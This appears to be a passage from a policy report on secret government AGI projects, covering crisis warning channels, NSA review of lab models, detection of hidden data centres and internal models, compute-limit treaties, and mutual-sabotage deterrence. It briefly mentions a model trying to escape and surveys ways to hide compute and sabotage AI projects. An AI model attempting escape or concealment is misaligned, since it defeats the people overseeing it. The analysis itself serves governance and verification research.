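For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, around 1960, it cut the time for such a message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system could carry a warning that a model was trying to escape, but it would be of little use unless someone who received the warning had the authority and the nerve to stop the project.

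The project would also need legal powers and a plan for what to do if it succeeded. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the supply of essential goods and require companies to accept certain defence contracts. The government might use it to buy up so much compute that private companies could no longer train frontier models, though lawyers disagree about whether it could do this without approval from Congress or the courts. Hastings-Woodhouse wants leaders to plan from the start how they would use AGI without violence, taking away rivals' sovereignty or provoking retaliation. She accepts that this may be impossible, in which case she thinks they should turn to diplomacy.

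She also wants the project to remain willing to give up on AGI if it can't build it safely, which may be the hardest condition to meet. The Manhattan Project carried on after its leaders learned there was no German bomb, and an AI project would have thousands of employees and a lot of public money committed to finishing. Putting the researchers and chips in a few secure places would also give an attacker fewer targets to hit.

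### What the government is doing now

The Genesis Mission sounds more like a superintelligence project than it is. President Trump launched it in November 2025 under the Department of Energy. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Several agencies contribute to it. It is a $5 billion project, according to Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, which is a twentieth of the lowest figure promised for Stargate, the private data-centre venture.

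In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose nearly 300 projects in energy, basic science and national security, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). In October it announced 12 larger awards totaling $159 million and averaging about $13 million each. One team will simulate an experimental fusion machine, another will map underground reservoirs for geothermal power, and a third will design chips that survive in space. These are ordinary scientific uses of AI, and none involves training a frontier model to outthink people at everything.

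The name could still mislead a foreign observer. The Department of Energy's October announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" throughout, following the White House's new term for AI. A Chinese official who saw only the title might think Washington had announced exactly the project Beijing should fear. The programme also joins the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI into one system, which a future government could put to other uses.

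The same problem affects the "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a task force that will consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and AI companies, which would be an unlikely way to start a secret laboratory.

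Government access to unreleased models is much less open. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines some of these models and occasionally slows them down. It also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unnamed models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The arrangement gives the government some knowledge of the labs' best systems and some power to hold them back. But the companies still choose what to train, and they can keep using a model internally if the government only blocks its release.

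Secret regulation has its own drawback. If Washington blocks a dangerous model without announcing it, China won't know that it showed restraint and may suspect that the government has kept the model for itself.

### The encryption findings of late 2026

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. RSA, a widely used system, relies on it being hard to work out which two large prime numbers someone has multiplied together. A government that found a quick way to do this could read other countries' messages or forge their digital signatures, so it would have a strong reason to keep the method secret.

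Starting in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government AI-testing body, that they were progressing on this kind of mathematics much faster than expected. These talks stayed secret for months. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

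On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says any further work was to be limited to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every lab agreed. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. But on 8 December the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Both accounts of the request rely on unnamed sources, so the public can't tell exactly what the agency asked for.

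In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption now protecting the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and didn't affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they didn't announce a pause.

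On 30 November, Anthropic did publish some of its other results, in four papers on lattice cryptography, a newer kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. One paper described a new attack, but outside experts concluded that it didn't break the American standards. The *Financial Times* reported that the labs' unpublished findings, not these papers, had prompted the NSA to warn organisations to replace older encryption.

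If the reports are right, this is a small example of how private research could become a secret national project. But the reported request covered one subject, and the companies soon told the public that the findings existed. Nothing in the reports suggests that the NSA took over the models themselves.

The secrecy has so far hidden the labs' methods much better than it has hidden the fact that they found something. Organisations wouldn't replace their encryption without a warning, and foreign researchers learned from that warning where to look.

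The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She argues nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The two companies' independent findings support her, since they suggest any developer with a good enough model could find the weaknesses too. Defenders also need research to learn which systems are safe.

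A short delay in publishing the methods could still help if banks, governments and software companies used it to replace vulnerable encryption. How long they have depends partly on how close Chinese labs are to the same discoveries, which the American government may not know.

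## Could a secret project be found before it succeeds?

Foreign intelligence agencies would probably find a secret project that needed a very large new data centre, because it would take a long time to build and stand out in satellite photographs. They would be much less likely to find a small site, or a secret model inside a data centre they already knew about. Several groups have designed agreements to rule out secret projects, but these depend on finding chips that a government hasn't declared, which will get harder as powerful AI needs fewer of them.

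### What each kind of evidence can show

Algorithms, training data and skilled staff leave few traces that a foreign government can see, but thousands of chips are harder to hide because they need a building, electricity and cooling. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) therefore treats compute as one of the most promising things to check, since every frontier developer needs a lot of it.

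Analysts can estimate a site's computing power from satellite photographs of its cooling equipment, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's Horinger data centre. Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, a public directory of large sites, combines such photographs with building permits and knowledge of how companies construct data centres. Its *Google Omaha* entry estimates that Google's site in Nebraska has 237 megawatts (MW) of power for its computers and the computing capacity of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It projects capacity equal to more than 900,000 H100s by the third quarter of 2028. Satellites can photograph a building site without anyone's permission, long before any chips arrive, but the photographs don't show who will use the computers. Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site and marks the entry "speculative".

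Electricity records can also point to a data centre. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre uses about the same amount around the clock. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that cold stores, telephone exchanges, some factories and cryptocurrency mines do too. American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States alone. A steady load is therefore only a reason to look more closely. The records belong to the electricity company, and a government with a secret project is unlikely to hand them over.

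Sales records can show who owns most of the world's frontier AI chips, but not where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to small companies and unknown buyers. But Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the chips, partly because it has looked only for large sites. Smuggled chips have no reliable records. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* concludes that smugglers are probably bringing large volumes into China and that existing laws make it difficult to collect detailed data.

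Intercepted communications can reveal a project's purpose, which photographs and invoices rarely do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that agencies can also trace payments to spot chip rentals and unusual hiring. Nobody outside the agencies knows how often this works.

People may be the best source on a project that looks ordinary from outside. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have skills relevant to frontier AI development, few enough that an intelligence agency could notice if a group of them disappeared from public view. Some might talk, as insiders did about China's secret chip machine. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposed a secret state project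 would risk prison or worse, so he also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. However, a single informant can be wrong or lying, so a government would want other evidence before acting.

### How small a site can be found?

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, smaller data centres are harder to detect. Satellites can usually pick out a data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 MW, because it has the kind of cooling plant normally found on much larger buildings. A site a tenth of that size has cooling equipment that resembles a hospital's or a hotel's. A site of 100 H100-equivalents has nothing distinctive on the outside.

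The last column of the table gives the time each site would need to perform 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training runs of 2025. The times are based on an assumed rate of 4 × 10^14 operations a second per H100-equivalent, about 40 percent of the chip's maximum.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Can outsiders find it if nobody is hiding it? | Time to do 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
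| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually | 9 to 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much less often | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Not by satellite | 79 years |

A site that satellites would probably miss is therefore too small to repeat one of those runs in a reasonable time. A site near the limit of detection could repeat one in under a year, but the leading developers would have advanced further by then.

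The evidence for the 10 MW limit is weak. It comes mainly from a program by Joshua Clymer that tries to recognise data centres. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many there were. It missed all four sites below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a single open-source study can't establish the smallest site anyone could find, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

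These figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They expect that further work could trace most of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for as a very rough upper bound. Those chips are far more likely to belong to thousands of ordinary businesses than to be in a single hidden site. Such a site would be about as big as Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, if each chip were as powerful as an H100.

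### What an empty search proves

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival has a secret project, searches for one and finds nothing. The more likely the search was to find a project if one existed, the more the government should lower its estimate.

In 1,000 such situations, the rival would have a project in 100 and no project in 900. A search with an 80 percent chance of finding a project would find 80 of the 100 and miss 20. It would therefore find nothing 920 times, and a project would exist in 20 of those cases, or about 2 percent. A search with a 30 percent chance would miss 70 projects and find nothing 970 times, so finding nothing would lower the probability that a project exists only from 10 percent to about 7 percent.

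If a second search with an 80 percent chance of success also found nothing, the 2 percent would fall to less than half a percent, provided the second search could find what the first had missed. Two searches that both look for cooling plants will tend to miss the same sites. The result also depends on the government's first guess. If it initially thought a project was as likely as not, a search with an 80 percent chance of success that found nothing would leave the probability at 17 percent, which might still be enough to keep it racing. When General Groves refused to rule out a German bomb in early 1944, he was treating the Allies' search as weak.

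A thorough search also produces false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that the world has between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres above 1,000 H100-equivalents, besides other buildings with similar cooling. If analysts checked 10,000 innocent buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, they would have 100 false leads to investigate alongside any real one.

Analysts also have to find a secret project in time. Suppose they have a 10 percent chance of discovering it in any given month. If the project needs two years to build a data centre and then nine months to train a model, they have a 97 percent chance of finding it before training ends. If it uses an existing data centre, they have only nine months, and the chance falls to 61 percent. The monthly chance would probably also be lower in that case, since there would be no construction to see.

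### How often intelligence agencies found secret nuclear projects

Nobody knows how likely a search for a secret AI project is to succeed. The best historical record comes from nuclear weapons projects, although most of them had much more distinctive equipment than an AI project would.

The United States quickly detected the first Soviet atomic test, but it had not detected how far the project had progressed. The Soviet Union tested the bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust from the explosion on its filters. On 20 September, three days before Truman announced the test, the CIA circulated an estimate that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. American intelligence had badly underestimated how fast the Soviet Union was producing plutonium, although the first Soviet production reactor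 had started up in June 1948.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites through the 1980s and reported nothing wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. That June, following up intelligence, they photographed trucks carrying large pieces of uranium enrichment equipment, and in July Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme, which had employed thousands of people. The coalition's target list had included two nuclear sites at the start of the war, but inspectors eventually identified more than twenty. Western analysts had paid little attention to one of Iraq's main enrichment methods, which used huge magnets, because the Americans had abandoned it as inefficient after the Manhattan Project.

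Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert around 2001, with North Korean help. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite photographs but couldn't tell what it was for. In 2007 Israel and the United States obtained photographs taken inside, which showed a reactor much like one in North Korea. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor that September, when it was nearly ready to operate. The IAEA learned of the reactor from the American government the following April. To make a bomb, Syria would also have needed a plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's fuel, and American analysts had still not found one.

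Foreign governments found the Syrian project just in time, the Iraqi one because of a war, and the Soviet one after it had succeeded. Three famous cases can't give a reliable success rate, and a project that nobody discovered would be missing from the record. But the cases suggest that a government shouldn't assume its search has an 80 percent chance of success. Photographs from inside the building settled the matter in Syria, after satellites had already shown the outside.

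American agencies later made the opposite mistake. In 2002 they judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but investigators found after the 2003 invasion that it wasn't. Analysts may have been more inclined to believe Iraq was rebuilding because they had missed a real programme in the 1980s.

A secret AI project would be harder to find than these nuclear ones in two ways. Scher notes that it has no large equipment apart from its chips and data centres. A successful training run also produces nothing like radioactive dust, so a rival might not know about it even afterwards.

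Baker (2023) is more optimistic in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*. He reviewed three types of nuclear arms-control agreement and concluded that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. Inspection has also improved since the failure in Iraq, because in 1997 the IAEA adopted rules that let inspectors visit undeclared sites in countries that accept the rules. But Baker was thinking especially of AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips, and his argument will weaken if developers come to need only hundreds.

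### When the data centre is known but the model is hidden

Iraq did some of its secret research at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors visited regularly, in buildings they weren't inspecting. Similarly, a rival may know a known AI company's address, its power supply and roughly how many chips it has without knowing what models are running there. Epoch AI acknowledges that even perfect knowledge of a building might not reveal who uses it or how heavily, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

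Developers have kept finished models to themselves for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). The delays may get longer once models can do AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep such models internal, while a fifth expected labs to release them. One researcher thought a lab would never release its most capable model and would sell only cheaper models distilled from it.

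The best public evidence about what outsiders miss comes from the evaluation group METR, which Anthropic gave unusual access to its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that this was hard to see from outside. Someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could explain their scores as a single jump when the company introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old pace, but that explanation doesn't fit once the internal models are included.

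Other readers of METR's report think the public data were more informative than that. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that a public index of AI capabilities also shows Anthropic's progress speeding up in late 2025. He compares this to a similar change at OpenAI in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and suggests that Anthropic may simply have had the same speed-up later.

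The capability gap between unreleased and public models may also have been small. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) calculated from METR's graph that two unreleased Anthropic models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models of the same date, or about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year. One of the two was "Model 2", which Anthropic had disclosed in August and which was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The calculation covers only these two models, though, and the people Axios interviewed in December described a much bigger gap at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

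What Anthropic told the public also differed from what it told METR. Its public report in August said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of a speedup of just under two times, but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

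Anthropic let METR publish METR's main conclusions but, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A Chinese official reading those conclusions would have to trust an American evaluator's judgement of an American company. The official would have even less evidence about a government project, since no state has to give METR access.

New disclosure rules would help regulators at home more than rivals abroad. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that regulators can't independently learn which internal systems a company has or what those systems can do, and often need this information before they can demand it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that companies report on any model they use for privileged work such as AI research, whether or not the public can use it. METR's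 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* recommends disclosing the dangerous capabilities of unreleased models and giving whistleblowers much stronger protections. A government that wanted to hide a company's best model could exempt it from all these rules, though a whistleblower might still reveal it.

Inspectors inside a data centre could learn much more. They might ask the developer to declare each training run, then repeat randomly chosen parts on chips they trusted and check that the results matched. They would also check whether the declared work accounted for all the chips. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors confirm that 60,000 are training a declared model and 30,000 are serving customers. The remaining 10,000 could do 10^26 FLOP in under ten months, so the inspectors would have to account for nearly every chip.

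Inspectors would also need to know something about what the models were doing. A check that could only tell training from ordinary use would miss thousands of copies of a finished model working on cyberattacks or designing the next model. But inspectors who could read the models' work would also see trade and military secrets, so neither government is likely to admit them without a very good reason. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to in 2026 doesn't include inspections.

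### A treaty that bans large training runs

The most detailed proposal for stopping secret projects is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train R1, so the treaty would prohibit another run of that size.

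To enforce this, the coalition would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Governments would search for existing chips using sales records, compulsory declarations, intelligence, electricity data, short-notice inspections and tips from whistleblowers.

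New chips should be easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think the coalition could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre and, if that failed, halt production. Governments would then have to find only the chips that already existed when the treaty began. But they don't analyse how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the main difficulty with a secret national project, because a country's chip registry is of little use to its rival if the government keeping it is also hiding chips.

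The difficulty of the search would depend on where the treaty sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which name a limit. The four are Scher and colleagues' treaty, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and co-authors, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and co-authors, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table gives the smallest site that could break each limit within a year, assuming the same chip speed as before.

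| Proposal | Largest training run allowed | Smallest site that could exceed it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | about 80 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and co-authors | 10^25 FLOP | about 800 |
| Miotti and co-authors; Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | about 80,000 |

Satellites could probably find a site of 80,000 H100-equivalents, but a limit of 10^27 FLOP allows training runs several times larger than the biggest of 2025. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is much safer if large models are dangerous, but enforcing it requires finding sites that satellites can't identify. Scher and colleagues' 16-chip rule leaves some margin, since a group that small would need about five years to exceed the 10^24 limit. Two of the eight proposals, Al Ramiah's and Aguirre's, include no measures for finding hidden sites.

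Any fixed limit also gets weaker with time. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated for 2012 to 2023, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today will take 10^24 in a little over two years. A project that needs a 10,000-chip site today could then use a 1,000-chip site, which is much harder to find. The coalition could keep lowering the limit, but it would have to search for smaller sites and restrict more ordinary users each time.

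### Restrictions on research

Scher and colleagues' treaty would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient, to stop the compute requirement from falling. Violations would be very hard to detect. According to an analysis Scher cites, about half of the improvements used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

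Researchers would still need many more chips to test their ideas in large models, since some improvements appear only at scale. A legal ban would also make their work a crime. Scher guesses that a ban would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. It would probably deter private researchers more than state employees whose government had ordered the work.

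Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support such a ban, eight of them aimed at secret projects. He thinks the most promising is to protect and reward whistleblowers, followed by ordinary intelligence work and interviews with researchers. He also suggests international search warrants. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No country has ever demanded one, so it is hard to know whether a great power would open a sensitive building to inspectors.

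Inspectors could work full-time in the offices of companies that had declared themselves, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could read the companies' code and report only whether it broke the rules, which would keep most trade secrets from the inspectors. Neither measure would reveal an undeclared laboratory.

Automation could make many methods for detecting secret projects obsolete, because most of them depend on people who might talk, defect or attract attention. If AI did nearly all the research, a project might need only a few dozen trusted staff.

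### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes an agreement that would slow AI development instead of stopping it. It presents this scenario, called "Plan A", as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI improves rapidly in the early 2030s, then both countries pause in the middle of the decade with models about as capable as human geniuses while researchers work on alignment.

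Each country would regulate its own companies and could check on the other. The plan would track 98.5 percent of AI chips, mostly in audited data centres. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99 percent of AI compute is in data centres large enough to declare, and that the equipment for checking them would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre. Some critics objected that tracking everyone's chips would create a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects this and describes the aim as a deal in which neither side could cheat.

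The plan doesn't require governments to find every chip. If 1.5 percent of today's 20.2 million chips escaped tracking, a secret project could have about 300,000, but the declared projects would have about 65 times as many. Rodriguez and Cox say that a secret project using smuggled chips therefore couldn't keep up. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, by contrast, the same hidden chips could produce the most powerful AI in the world, because everyone else would have stopped.

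This advantage would shrink during Plan A's pause. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimated, a project with one sixty-fifth of the compute could reach the declared projects' level in about four years, if it collected all the hidden chips and learned of every new idea. It would take longer if the pause also slowed the flow of ideas. A secret project might also reach a dangerous capability without catching up.

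*Additional research for Plan A* reports that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain. The plan also depends on timing. It assumes that engineers need one or two years to develop the checking equipment, and that governments have about ten years before someone could build up enough compute that nobody can track. Scher and colleagues think their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that new ways of developing AI could make it less effective.

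## Would the threat of sabotage stop a secret project?

The threat of sabotage would probably discourage a large project that rivals could see, but it would do much less to stop a secret one. It might even lead to secret projects, because a government that expects an attack has a reason to hide, scatter or bury its chips. To deter a secret project, a rival would need a good chance of finding it and stopping it in time. The government considering the project would also have to believe that its rival would leave it alone if it didn't go ahead.

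### The case for mutual sabotage

The idea comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared launch a nuclear attack because the other could still strike back. The argument has six steps:

1. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it or lose control.
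2. If it keeps control, it can dominate or destroy its rivals.
3. If it loses control, the system endangers everyone, including those rivals.
4. So a rival's superintelligence project threatens a state's survival either way.
5. States will act against such a threat if they can, and large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.
6. A state should therefore expect its rivals to disable any bid for superintelligence, which gives it a reason not to make one.

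Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, whether or not their governments realise it. But step 5 depends on states knowing about each other's projects.

They expect sabotage to start small and grow more severe if the project continues. The examples in the table are theirs.

| Step | Examples | Would the target notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones | Often not |
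| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data, making chips fail more often | Perhaps not, since training often goes wrong anyway |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power, deleting code | Yes |
| Physical attack | Firing missiles at a data centre or its power station | Yes |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI | Yes |

Several measures are meant to keep sabotage from turning into a war. Governments would explain in advance what they would do at each step, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack killed fewer people. They would allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems, and agree not to fortify their data centres. The model for that agreement is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable.

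Under MAD a state strikes back after an attack, while under MAIM it strikes first, at a project that hasn't yet harmed anyone. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable attack, a known attacker and near-certain retaliation. They think MAIM clearly lacks four and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this is the wrong test, because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out the sabotage. They are right that MAIM doesn't need those features, but a state that plans to strike first has even more need to see the danger coming and to recognise when it has become serious.

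### Deterring a project nobody can see

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. One is that the threatening state can tell when its rival has crossed the line. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that it could, since a rival might conceal its data centres or spread training across many sites. Even if the project were public, foreigners might misjudge how dangerous its models were.

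Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but gets them only if the threat already works. The state could instead threaten something it can see, such as AI projects that aren't dangerous or targets unrelated to AI. He notes that this would be close to blackmail and seems to have no precedent.

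Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They argue that without agreed rules and inspections, frightened governments would still consider attacking, but with less information. They also think foreign spies can already learn a lot, because security at most AI labs is "remarkably lax".

This is a good defence of MAIM against the charge that it causes the instability, but it doesn't show that MAIM would deter a hidden project. Lax security at commercial labs is also weak evidence about a project that a government designed to be secret from the start.

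### Where the line would be

Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. Wildeford and Delaney reply that a state could approach any such line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Abecassis adds that a model trained to write software will also tend to become better at AI research, and that developers can't reliably predict how good it will be.

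Outsiders would find it hard to see when a developer crossed this line. If OpenAI had told its 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents to design a better model instead, the building, the chips and the electricity use could have looked much the same.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter without specifying exactly what would trigger retaliation. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also think small acts of sabotage would warn a state that it was going too far. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

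Their comparison is weak because a lab could automate its research gradually without anyone deciding to cross a line, whereas no government brings down another country's power grid by accident. Even experts with access to a lab's records can disagree about how much AI has sped up its work. A vague threat might also lead a government to hide its research from its rival without slowing it.

### Whether a delay would be enough

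Abecassis thinks sabotage would usually delay a project rather than end it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to one made before the damage. He notes that even Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the simulation games he has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept making progress.

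The threat of a delay may not deter a government that expects superintelligence to make it permanently safe. Abecassis argues that to deter such a government, a rival would probably have to threaten wider punishment, which is much more likely to start a war.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises a related problem. A government loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or refuses and suffers a successful attack. If that loss is the only penalty, the government might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

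Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence altogether. A government that expects sabotage has to spend money and time on defences, and it might switch to safer methods if rivals threatened only the riskiest ones. If it kept going regardless, its rivals would have clearer grounds for stronger action.

Delaying a project could protect a rival, because the danger to the rival depends on the size of the lead. If American models are only several months ahead of Chinese ones, a six-month setback could erase much or perhaps all of that lead. But sabotage can cause this delay only if the saboteur knows which project to attack. Damaging an American company's public model would achieve little if the government had a better one elsewhere.

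### The risk of war

In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney argue that China might therefore prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja, on the other side of the debate, cite America's nuclear threats as evidence that vague threats work, but those threats could also deter China from carrying out the sabotage that MAIM requires.

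In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. He also repeats a warning from his earlier paper with Rehman and Mueller that constant suspicion could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is itself aggressive, so sabotaging it would be self-defence. They expect governments to accept this as they come to understand superintelligence, much as they came to accept MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also think that starting with mild sabotage would give the other side time to back down. Governments may eventually accept the self-defence argument, but the target of an attack also has to accept it, and an American president whose data centres had just lost power might not.

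In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If China did, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. These are one analyst's guesses, and he adds that even a successful standoff might not last if one country tried to build superintelligence in secret.

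### How the threat could create secret projects

A government that fears sabotage can give up its project or make it harder to attack. Several American analysts have already recommended the second. Mazarr suggests "hiding, concealing and dispersing" parts of the country's AI infrastructure, as well as hardening it. Wildeford and Delaney describe a similar strategy, in which the United States would also make its progress hard for rivals to judge. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

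Each way of protecting a project causes a different problem for an attacker.

| Protection | The attacker's problem | Main cost to the project |
|---|---|---|
| Building a hidden data centre | It doesn't know where to strike | Secret purchases of chips and power |
| Hiding the best model in a known data centre | It knows where to strike but not when | Lost sales and less outside testing |
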